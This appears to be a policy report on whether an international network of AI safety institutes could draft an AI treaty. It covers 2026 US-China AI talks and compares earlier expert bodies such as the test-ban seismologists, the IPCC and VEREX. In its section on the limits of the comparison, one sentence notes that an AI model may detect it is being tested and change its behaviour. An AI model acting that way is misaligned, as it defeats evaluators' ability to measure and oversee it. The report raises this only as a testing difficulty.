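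At the New York meeting, Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. He excluded chip export controls from the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

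Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report through the channel or what a notification would contain. A month later, the US centre and two security agencies defined a significant incident in their guidance for AI developers, so the American side at least has a text it could offer.

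The two governments also described the agreement in different words. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to use the term, while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, wrote of "artificial intelligence". Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, had expected the two sides to use the first meeting to try to agree on what counts as a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most advanced (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The September announcements did not define a frontier model.

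### Testing practices and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent gave a speech in New York on relations with China. He said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

This exchange is closer to the network's work than anything else the two governments have discussed. American officials could start by giving their Chinese counterparts the members' July guidance, which is already public. If Chinese evaluators found its terms and procedures useful, the two countries would have part of a common testing method before treaty negotiations began. But Bessent described the exchange as expected, not agreed, and gave no date for it.

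Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Since at least October, officials had been discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the meeting (The Star, *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks*, 2026). The leaders talked for about an hour (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

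In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The account mentions no new agreement or body for AI.

Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He is the only source for the agreement in Reuters' report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). The agreement would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other military action if Beijing understood it the same way.

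Neither Xinhua nor Reuters reported an exchange of testing practices in Shenzhen, or said whether the AI dialogue round due in November had taken place. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department had added to tension over technology by further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Does the US centre take part?

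Bessent and He lead the talks, and no official named in reports on the talks works at the US centre. The centre's staff may advise the American delegation, but neither government has announced a role for them. Before the first round, a source told Reuters that Kratsios and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, might attend. The Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios to help manage the centre, so his attendance would have given it an indirect link to the talks.

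The Treasury has a leading role at home as well as abroad. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government early access to advanced models. Trump put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of it. NIST, the centre's parent agency, is only consulted, and Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the arrangement would connect with the centre's testing.

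American officials could therefore discuss test methods with China without the people who run the tests. MacCarthy and Schonander warned against this in July and urged both governments to send senior officials together with technical experts, to avoid repeating the mismatch in Geneva. If the centre joined the talks, it could present the network's methods and report Chinese objections to the other members.

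American analysts disagree about what the dialogue should achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists to meet regularly, without bargaining or aiming for a binding treaty. They regret China's exclusion from the network and think the bilateral talks could later grow into a similar non-regulatory group. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser degree, American capabilities. A Chinese scholar whose views the newsletter aisafetychina summarised is closer to MacCarthy and Schonander. She called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow work, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a dialogue on terminology.

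MacCarthy and Schonander's approach is easier to start and would produce much of the material for a technical annex, but not the obligations that give an annex its purpose. McGuire's constraints would need thresholds and ways to measure them, so his approach would give the institutes more to do if the two governments ever accepted it.

### An organisation in Shanghai

China has meanwhile set out to create its own AI organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, its future headquarters. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

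Ratification has barely begun. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that the Standing Committee of China's legislature had approved the agreement, making China the first founding member to do so. The report gives little detail and lacks official confirmation. It also counts 38 founding members, perhaps because more countries joined after the ceremony. Even if the report is correct, China would normally still have to deposit its instrument of ratification.

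The new organisation will have the legal foundation that the network lacks, because its members are creating it by treaty. Governments could more easily give such a body a role in negotiations. But its stated priorities differ from the network's. China wants it to help developing countries build their AI capabilities and to promote a "fair and reasonable" system of global governance. The organisation has not yet shown that it can test advanced models, which is the network's main strength.

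The two groups could in principle divide the work, with the Shanghai organisation giving developing countries a voice and the network supplying measurements. They could also support rival texts. Tanner and colleagues see the organisation as part of China's ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI. The US is unlikely to negotiate through a body that China proposed and hosts, and Beijing would be just as suspicious of a full draft from the network.

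### American opposition to global rules

On the day he met Xi, Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He also said that AI had "some bad elements" that governments had to manage very carefully. The incident channel and the reported military understanding suggest that he accepts limited arrangements with China if they do not restrict American companies.

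China has moved some way towards the American position, at least on paper. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina around the start of September, it signed the Carolina Principles, which discourage governments from making rules specifically for AI. That makes it harder to argue that Beijing is waiting for a strict treaty and only Washington is blocking it.

Trump's opposition to global rules is a more immediate problem for the network than China's absence. While it lasts, American officials are unlikely to get the written authority they need for treaty talks. The US centre can keep writing voluntary guidance with the other members, but its staff might have to withdraw from work on a draft annex.

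### Would China join a treaty it did not help to write?

China could join a treaty written without it, though some people argue otherwise. A state can legally accede to a treaty that others negotiated if the treaty allows it, and China has done so before. The government in Beijing took no part in negotiating the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but joined it in 1992. It joined the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1997.

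These examples are less encouraging than they look. China took 24 years to join the first treaty and 28 to join the second. An AI treaty could hardly wait that long, because the tests in its annex may be out of date within two years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also suited China better than most countries. It recognised as nuclear-weapon states those that had exploded a device before 1967, and China had done so in 1964, so it could join and keep its weapons. An AI treaty would probably require Chinese companies to give something up.

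China therefore seems unlikely to join soon if others have already settled what it must do. This counts most against using the network as lead negotiator, because Chinese officials have little reason to confide in a group that excludes them and has a British coordinator.

The objection also applies, less strongly, to a complete draft by the network. Chinese negotiators could amend it, but they would have to start from a structure, definitions and duties that others had chosen. They could just as easily propose their own draft. There would then be two competing drafts, and countries aligned with neither side might prefer to start again.

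China's absence matters least for a technical annex. China can accept statistical methods such as confidence intervals without having helped develop them, and its laboratories can check a published procedure by running it. But because the network's members based much of their guidance on American work, Chinese experts would have good reason to look for choices that favour American models. They would also ask who holds the secret test questions, which would be harder to answer to their satisfaction than any question about statistics.

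### Writing first and admitting China later

The opposite claim is that a smaller group should write the text first and bring China in afterwards, mainly because this would be faster. The ten members took 20 months to produce their first guidance, although they already trusted each other. Including a rival from the start could slow the work or limit the text to what everyone already accepts. Cold War expert groups included rivals from the beginning, but their governments had asked them to work together.

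China's admission to the World Trade Organization shows that a country can join after others have written the rules, but that this can take many years. China joined in 2001, after negotiating its terms with the existing members for about 15 years. It accepted their rules because it wanted access to their markets. A treaty that limited dangerous AI would offer a weaker incentive, since a country outside it would gain some of the safety without accepting the limits. The first members would need to offer something else, such as access to advanced chips, but the American government has so far kept chips out of its talks with China on AI risks.

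The plan also depends on who joins the smaller group. If Trump's position kept the US out as well, the remaining countries would have at most a tenth of the computing power in the UN panel's estimate. Their treaty might set an example and provide some useful definitions, but it would bind very few of the companies that build the most advanced models.

Drafting before China joins works best for an annex. The institutes can develop measurement methods now, publish them and revise them when Chinese experts object. If the treaty allowed its parties to amend annexes by a short procedure, China could join first and press for changes to the methods later. The network's members would only have to avoid presenting their first version as final.

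If the smaller group wrote a complete draft without China, it would have to be willing to reopen the text later. This would be easier if the ten governments had treated the draft as a proposal, because a treaty they had already ratified would be slow to change. The members could therefore finish the technical parts early and leave the duties, the voting rules and the treatment of latecomers in brackets until China joined the negotiations.

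The most difficult bargain in an AI treaty would be between the US and China. A network without China cannot make that bargain on China's behalf, so drafting a text first would not help it become lead negotiator. If the two governments ever want such a bargain, they can begin in the direct channel they already have. The institutes would then be most useful as a source of test methods that both sides could check.

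## How expert bodies have contributed to earlier treaties

Governments have often asked scientists or regulators, sometimes including experts from rival countries, to write the technical parts of an international agreement. The best-documented example is the Group of Scientific Experts, a committee of seismologists that designed and tested much of the monitoring system for the 1996 ban on nuclear test explosions. Four other bodies are useful for comparison. The UN's climate panel wrote the methods for counting emissions under the Kyoto Protocol, and expert panels advise the countries that protect the ozone layer. A group called VEREX studied how to verify the ban on biological weapons, and the Basel Committee wrote rules for banks without any treaty.

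### Seismologists from both sides of the Cold War

The hardest part of verifying a nuclear test ban was telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Experts from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, discussed the problem in Geneva in 1958. They considered a worldwide network of 170 or 180 control posts, which would still have left some events unexplained. Console (2025), an Italian seismologist who took part in the later work, reports in *The GSE Story* that the Soviet side expected about 20 such events a year to need inspection and the American side about 100. Each inspection could bring foreigners onto Soviet territory, so even a technical estimate had political consequences. Nobody built the network, and the partial test ban of 1963 left underground tests legal.

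Occasional expert meetings continued until 1973. Two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, then concluded that these meetings would never produce a concrete result, and that a permanent group needed a clear political mandate. Sweden proposed such a group. On 22 July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference, where governments negotiated arms control, set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its task was to "specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system", according to *Process Toward a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*. Governments could agree to this without promising to ban anything. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union held separate, unsuccessful talks on a ban from 1977 to 1980, and the Geneva conference did not start negotiating the treaty until 1994.

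Soviet experts missed the group's first session in August 1976 but had joined by the fourth, a year later. Members of both Cold War alliances took part, as did India and several neutral countries. By July 1986 a Chinese expert was attending too.

For its first ten years the group moved slowly, mainly because the Soviet Union and its allies wanted small steps. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismological institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who worked there, describes a sudden change after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador supported the exchange of full seismic recordings, which had been contentious. Soviet experts also began attending workshops outside Geneva. The group could take advantage of this quickly because it already had a design to improve, and it published a revised one in 1989.

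The group had only two chairmen in 20 years, both Swedish, and Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary throughout. The conference gave it long mandates and let it choose its own leaders. Institutes in the participating countries did most of the work between sessions, at their own governments' expense.

### Three tests of a monitoring system

The group ran three large exercises, using mainly natural earthquakes, to find out whether countries could collect seismic data and analyse it together.

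| Start | Duration | Participation | Data centres | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1984 | Two months | 75 stations in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | Equipment and standards needed more work |
| April 1991 | Seven weeks | 60 stations in 34 countries | The same three and Canberra | The final system should have only one centre |
| January 1995 | Five years | 60 countries and 133 stations by the end | Arlington | A working prototype |

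In 1984 the stations sent only basic readings, such as when a signal arrived and how strong it was, over a network that weather services used. In 1991 they also sent segments of the recordings, which let analysts check and correct the first estimates. The four centres took turns merging everyone's results into a single list of events. The exercise led the group to recommend a single centre, despite the obvious political appeal of giving Moscow and Arlington one each.

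The 1995 exercise tested the complete system. Primary stations sent data continuously to the centre in Arlington, and auxiliary stations supplied more when analysts asked for it. Ringdal and colleagues put the centre's staff at about 50 and its cost at an estimated $30 million a year. The United States paid, and scientists from other countries came to work there. Participation was voluntary, and members settled most disagreements easily because they had learned to trust each other.

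Seismologists also helped settle an argument about an existing treaty. In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and some Americans suspected that the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lay on old, stable rock that carried seismic energy further than the younger rock in Nevada, so Soviet tests looked bigger than they were. In 1988 each country set off a calibration explosion at its own site while the other measured it with instruments on the spot. The two explosions were of similar size, but a Norwegian station had recorded magnitudes of 5.1 for the one in Nevada and 6.9 for the one in Kazakhstan. Norwegian scientists got a better estimate from a different type of seismic wave.

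The United States and the Soviet Union had accepted a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests for years before their experts could agree on how to measure compliance. The remedy in 1988 required each government to let the other's experts measure one of its nuclear tests, which was highly sensitive. Parties to an AI treaty could also struggle to agree on how to measure compliance if, for example, a test of dangerous capabilities worked better in English than in Chinese.

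### What entered the test ban treaty

When the Conference on Disarmament opened negotiations in Geneva, it told its committee to take the seismologists' work into account, according to its *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1995). Despite the seismologists' long preparation, governments still wrote their own competing papers, which the report also lists. The United States, Russia, Canada and Australia each submitted a plan for a monitoring system on the same day in November 1994, and China proposed a system of satellites.

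The group's work still gave the negotiators most of the seismic system. The treaty's 50 primary seismic stations came largely from those in the 1995 exercise. The group proposed 128 auxiliary stations, and negotiators settled on 120 after some changes. They also adopted the group's design for an international data centre. In 2000 the United States donated the Arlington centre's software to the new treaty organisation in Vienna. The system had by then been running for years, before it was needed for the treaty.

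Negotiators split the results between the treaty and separate manuals (CTBTO, 2023). The station lists are in an annex to the treaty's protocol and are legally part of the treaty. More detailed operating procedures are in the manuals, a form of incorporation by reference. The CTBTO's technical staff write the manuals and can change them with the approval of its Executive Council, which has 51 member countries.

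Changing a station on the list takes longer. The Executive Council has 90 days to recommend a technical change, which then passes if no party objects within another 90 days. If any party objects, a conference of all the parties decides. A station change normally takes effect as soon as the parties learn of its approval, while other technical changes usually take 180 days more. Adding a new monitoring technology requires a full amendment, which is much harder to pass because a single opposing vote defeats it. Governments have never used these procedures because the treaty is not yet in force.

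The group's early work on seismic monitoring gave negotiators a better-tested system and saved money, but they could have reached an agreement without it. The treaty also needed stations to detect radioactive particles, sound waves in the ocean and very low-frequency sound in the air. No international group had spent 18 years on these methods, as the group had on seismic monitoring, and experts had to explain the technologies to one another during the talks. NORSAR (1996) considered seismic monitoring the most developed of the four methods, largely because of the group, but negotiators agreed on all four networks in about the same time.

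### What diplomats decided

Diplomats decided what would count as a violation and who would judge it. They chose to ban every nuclear explosion, however small, after some discussion of allowing tests below a low threshold. They also decided that the data centre would report events and the member states would judge whether a country had cheated. An on-site inspection needs at least 30 votes in the Executive Council, whose membership the negotiators agreed on only at the last minute.

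The condition for entry into force was perhaps the most disputed part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Negotiators wanted all the nuclear powers, and countries close to having nuclear weapons, to join first. To avoid naming these countries, they required ratification by 44 states that had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the talks, so any one of the 44 can keep the treaty from taking effect. Eight had still not ratified it in 2021, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

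Experts did take part in some of the bargaining. When China asked for another ocean-sound station north of Norway, Russia refused. Ringdal and Svein Mykkeltveit, two members of the seismologists' group who were by then advising Norway in the talks, worked out an alternative with colleagues at home. Norway offered a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen that could pick up some of the same signals, and everyone accepted it. They could do this because they belonged to a national delegation in a group that the negotiating committee had set up. Many other seismologists entered the talks the same way.

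Specialists could not settle other disputes over stations. Russia complained that the system would monitor its Arctic test site more closely than the American site in Nevada, and the five nuclear powers agreed to move some stations. India refused to have any stations listed on its territory, so the negotiators replaced the names of its four stations with "to be determined".

The chairman of the negotiations, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, wrote the final text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In July 1996, 13 non-aligned countries tried one last time to change its preamble, but they were too late, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. India and Iran then blocked the treaty in Geneva, where every decision needed consensus. Seismological expertise could not have removed that obstacle. Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which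 adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3.

The monitoring system works anyway. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996, and the system has detected fewer than a dozen since, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025). It detected all six North Korean tests. An expert body's work can therefore be valuable even if the treaty that relies on it stalls.

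### Counting emissions under the Kyoto Protocol

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies created in 1988, began work on national emissions inventories in the early 1990s. Its basic method multiplies the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, such as the carbon dioxide released per tonne. Countries with poor data can use the panel's standard factors, while others may use their own more detailed ones. Most of the world's governments belong to the panel, including the United States, China and the main oil exporters.

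Article 5 of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol requires industrialised countries to estimate their greenhouse gas emissions using methods that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has accepted and the parties to the climate convention have agreed. If a country does not, reviewers can adjust its figures. The protocol therefore does not have to include technical detail such as how to measure methane from rice fields.

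Negotiators also controlled when a new method would take effect. Under Article 5, revisions to the methods, and to the values for comparing different gases, apply only to targets that governments adopt afterwards. A tonne of methane therefore counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide throughout the first target period, from 2008 to 2012, although the panel had raised its estimate to 25 in 2007. The parties knowingly accepted an outdated number because a country could otherwise have missed its target through a change in the science. Parties to an AI treaty would face a similar choice about whether to apply a better test to existing commitments.

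Governments set the Kyoto Protocol's emissions targets themselves, based on what each delegation would accept. The European Union accepted a cut of 8% from 1990 levels, the United States 7% and Japan 6%, while Australia could increase its emissions by 8%. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Governments also bargained over figures that looked scientific. In 2001 they capped the credit that Russia could claim for managing its forests at 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year, then raised the cap to 33 million tonnes a few months later because they needed Russia to ratify.

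### Revising the rules on ozone

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientific assessments informed the talks, but the treaty's own expert panels came later. Article 6 requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years and to convene panels of experts beforehand. The panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals.

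The parties can then tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty through an "adjustment", which binds every party without ratification. They try to reach consensus but can vote if that fails. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment.

In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals, CFCs. The American government had wanted a much deeper cut, while the European Community had at first wanted little more than a freeze. The panels' first reports appeared in 1989, and in 1990 the parties decided to end the use of CFCs in industrialised countries by 2000. In 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The panels gave governments reasons to act and information about substitutes, but the parties chose the dates.

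The expert panels' findings alone did not persuade China and India to join the Montreal Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries had agreed to set up a fund to help pay for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals.

### Experts on biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. In September 1991 its parties set up VEREX, an expert group, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, chaired its four meetings in 1992 and 1993. American, Russian and Chinese experts could take part. The work was urgent because President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme in breach of the convention.

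VEREX examined 21 measures, including satellite images, declarations by laboratories, interviews with staff and samples taken on site. It concluded that none would be enough alone but that some combinations could be useful. Its members mostly assessed measures on paper, whereas the seismologists spent years running a joint system.

In 1994 the parties created a new group, again under Tóth, to negotiate a binding protocol. The draft contained several measures VEREX had studied, including declarations and visits. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, more than six years into the negotiations. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and companies' trade secrets at risk.

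American companies and officials had worried about inspections for years before the US government changed in January 2001. AI developers would have similar concerns about their model weights and training methods. VEREX had identified the problem of commercial secrets, but it had no authority to decide how much risk a company or government should accept.

### Bank rules without a treaty

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of large industrial economies, created the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of a German bank disrupted international markets. The committee's members are central banks and bank supervisors. Its decisions have no legal force, so they take effect only when each country puts them into its own rules.

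In 1988 the Basel Committee agreed that international banks must hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A $100 loan to a company counted in full and required $8 of capital, while a typical mortgage of the same size counted for half and required $4. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard.

The regulators set this costly number themselves, with the governors' approval, and had to bargain over it like diplomats. The US and Britain first agreed on a common approach, which put pressure on Japan and the other members. Japan then won a rule that let its banks count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital.

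Members could carry out the agreement because they supervised banks at home, or worked closely with those who did. They also kept some freedom to depart from it. The EU later applied the committee's second set of standards to all its banks, while the US required only its largest banks to follow them. China did not become a member until 2009, after the financial crisis had exposed weaknesses in the rules.

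### The five cases side by side

| Expert body | Who gave the mandate | Were the main rivals inside? | When did the experts work? | What entered the legal text? | Who set the costly numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts | Geneva disarmament conference | Soviet Union within a year, China by 1986 | For 18 years before the talks, then during them | Station lists and the data centre's design | Governments |
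| Climate panel | Two UN bodies, later also treaty parties | Yes | Before, during and after the talks | Counting methods, by reference | Governments |
| Ozone panels | The treaty itself | Most at first, China and India from 1991–92 | After the treaty | Findings, if the parties adopt adjustments based on them | Governments |
| VEREX | Parties to an existing treaty | Yes | Just before the talks | Nothing, because the protocol failed | Nobody |
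| Basel Committee | Central bank governors | US, Japan and western Europe, China from 2009 | Without treaty talks | Capital rules, through national law | Regulators |

The four groups connected with treaties had mandates from bodies that already included governments on different sides of the argument. The network has no such mandate, and if its members' governments asked it for a treaty annex, the request would come from only one side. The 1976 mandate is probably the easiest to copy because it was to design a system, and governments could decide later whether to negotiate. A wider forum could likewise ask the institutes and Chinese laboratories to specify how to test a model for a particular dangerous capability.

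Soviet experts missed the seismologists' first meeting, so China's absence from the network has a precedent. But the Soviet Union already belonged to the conference that had set up the group and could send experts whenever it wanted, while China would need an invitation. Adan and colleagues suggested observer status for Chinese scientists, which would help with technical work but give them a lesser role than the Soviet seismologists, who were full participants in Geneva. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes how the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. If the network drafted a full treaty without China as a full participant, Beijing could easily see the draft the same way.

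The network's timing compares well with that of earlier expert bodies. The seismologists and the climate panel both developed methods before governments agreed on limits, and the institutes have started to do the same. Early work also remains useful through political delays if someone keeps it up to date. But it does not guarantee agreement, since the United States took part in VEREX for years and still rejected the result.

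The institutes also write the kind of material that has entered treaties. Their guidance on scoring and capability elicitation resembles the panel's inventory methods, and a treaty could refer to that guidance in the same way. The institutes are further from matching the seismologists, who handed over a system that was already running. The institutes' joint exercises lasted months and left no permanent equipment. The closest equivalent to the seismologists' system would be a shared testing service with secret questions, its own staff and regular trials, open to any country that joined a treaty. It would need much more funding than the network's members now spend together on joint work, since the Arlington centre's $30 million a year in the 1990s was three times the US centre's present budget, before adjusting for inflation.

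The clearest evidence for a limited role is who set the numbers that were costly to comply with. In the three completed treaties, governments decided how much to cut or what to ban, even where scientists had taken careful measurements. The Basel Committee is the exception. Like the network, it brings together specialised public bodies without a treaty. But bank supervisors could impose the 8% rule at home, whereas most of the network's members would have to ask another part of their government to apply a compute threshold.

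The seismologists also helped strike political bargains, including the one over Jan Mayen, but they did so as members of national delegations, after governments had opened negotiations. Experts from the institutes could similarly write methods in the network first and later advise their countries' negotiators. This would give the institutes more influence over a treaty than their formal role suggests, without making the network itself a negotiator.

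### How far the comparison goes

Five cases are too few to support a general rule, and these famous ones are a biased sample because historians are more likely to write about expert groups whose work influenced a treaty. Many other groups may have written careful reports that no negotiator read, and counting them would probably make expert bodies look less influential. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, used a large database of arms control agreements instead of a few chosen examples. It expects an AI treaty to need a new inspection model, probably a mixture of existing ones.

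It is also hard to tell what effect the experts had on the test ban. The ban followed the end of the Cold War and a pause in Soviet and American testing, and governments might have agreed to it in the 1990s even if the group had started ten years later. Admirers of the group have tried to repeat its method for verifying nuclear disarmament. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2019) describes four regional consultations on a similar group, held by VERTIC, a British non-profit. VERTIC had to ask governments whether they wanted such a group, which suggests that the political support the original group had in 1976 is not easy to reproduce.

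AI differs from most of these subjects in ways that matter to a drafter. Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found common objections to the comparison, including that AI has many civilian uses, that private companies lead its development and that outsiders find it hard to detect. She argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because it can identify arrangements that would fail for AI. Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a collection of case studies, recommends asking which functions AI governance needs rather than which old institution it should copy. Under that approach, the network could adopt the climate panel's way of revising methods without copying its other features.

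Measurement is probably the weakest part of the analogy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, considers AI's effects harder to measure and predict than those of climate change. An AI model may detect signs that it is being tested and change its behaviour, a problem seismologists did not have with underground explosions. Evaluators also have to replace their tests as models improve, whereas seismologists could reuse old recordings for decades.

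Technology also changed while the seismologists worked. Their first design, in 1978, relied on telex messages that carried about 80 bits a second. By 1991, more than a decade later, they were exchanging full recordings by satellite and had rewritten much of the design. The institutes might have to make a comparable change every year or two, which is a reason to keep AI test methods in manuals outside the treaty, where technical staff can revise them.

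*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. The seismologists had such a system by 1995, after almost 20 years of meetings. By the time the institutes had worked together for that long, the most advanced AI models of 2026 would be well out of date.

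## Proposals that give the institutes a role in a treaty

Some published designs for an AI treaty would give the institutes important jobs, mostly testing models and agreeing on test methods. None of the proposals reviewed here would have the network draft a whole treaty.

Three designs cover most of what a treaty would need. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which developers of large models would have to convince the institutes that the risk was acceptable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions for governing advanced AI, including an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and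 colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of an agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so.

| Job | Scholefield and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | The institutes | Governments, at AI summits | The agreement itself, then a new technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Testing models | The institutes or other public bodies | The institutes and other independent testers | The new technical body |
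| Stopping a risky model | States, if the institutes find the risk unacceptable | National regulators | The new technical body |
| Verifying compliance | States, perhaps with international inspectors | A new international agency | The new technical body, with separate American and Chinese checks |

### Who would write the text

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the US, wrote all fifteen articles of their draft agreement, but they expect the governments involved to write the actual one and experts to review it. Other outsiders have also drafted treaties. Scholefield and colleagues list a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil and a "Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation" by Tolga Bilge.

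Governments that want a starting text can already choose from several drafts. A draft from the network would have more official weight because its members belong to governments. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and a draft from the network would face the same obstacle.

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expected the institutes' meetings to be "in-depth and technical" and governments to settle general policy at the AI summits. At the Seoul summit, governments had said they would identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. Belfield hoped that later summits would turn such plans into common standards. He also suggested a permanent secretariat for the summits, since each host government provides a new one.

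This division would keep the institutes out of political bargaining, but it depends on the summits taking up the difficult questions. Each host shapes the programme. France, for example, gave its 2025 summit five themes, including culture and the labour market. If the institutes considered the thresholds too political and the host had other priorities, nobody might set them.

Another option is a framework convention, a treaty that sets out broad duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. According to Scholefield and colleagues, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour this for AI and recommend listing the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each. The institutes could then prepare a protocol on testing while diplomats worked on the main treaty. But states usually have to ratify a protocol separately, so it would take longer to enter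 into force than an annex.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report co-led from Beijing and Cambridge, calls instead for a UN-centred system. Its contributors include staff of CAICT and the Shanghai AI Lab, two of the most likely Chinese counterparts to the institutes. The report mentions the network among the actions of individual countries, as something the United States promoted. This suggests that Chinese experts might treat a full draft from the network as an American one, although the report is not official Chinese policy.

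### Three groups that could set standards

The proposal that comes closest to making the institutes negotiators is about voluntary standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups of countries that could write such standards. It judges each group on responsiveness (how fast the group could write and revise a standard), legitimacy (how widely others would accept the result) and technical expertise.

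| Group | Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | Institutes of the ten countries and the EU that signed in Seoul | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| US and China | The two countries, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
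| Globally inclusive | Members of the main international standards committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Methods for interpreting what happens inside a model |

The second group of proposals would have the institutes negotiate standards with a Chinese counterpart. If Beijing disliked being outnumbered by American allies, the US centre and one Chinese body could meet alone. Either way, the institutes would be negotiating a text with a rival, which the network has never done.

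The third group of proposals would give the institutes the smallest role. The committee belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and had 39 participating members in August 2024. Each country has one representative in ISO, usually its national standards body, so an institute could only advise that body or supply an expert. The committee typically revises a standard every five years, which is too slow for a test of AI capabilities. ISO also charges for most of its standards, whereas the institutes can publish theirs for free.

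Fort thought the first group was a good place to agree on safety thresholds because its members have similar values and a similar "risk appetite". That makes sense for a standard that applies only to those members. In a treaty that included China, however, a threshold based on ten friendly governments' tolerance of risk would be the part that other countries would be least willing to accept. The first group is better suited to writing test methods than to setting thresholds.

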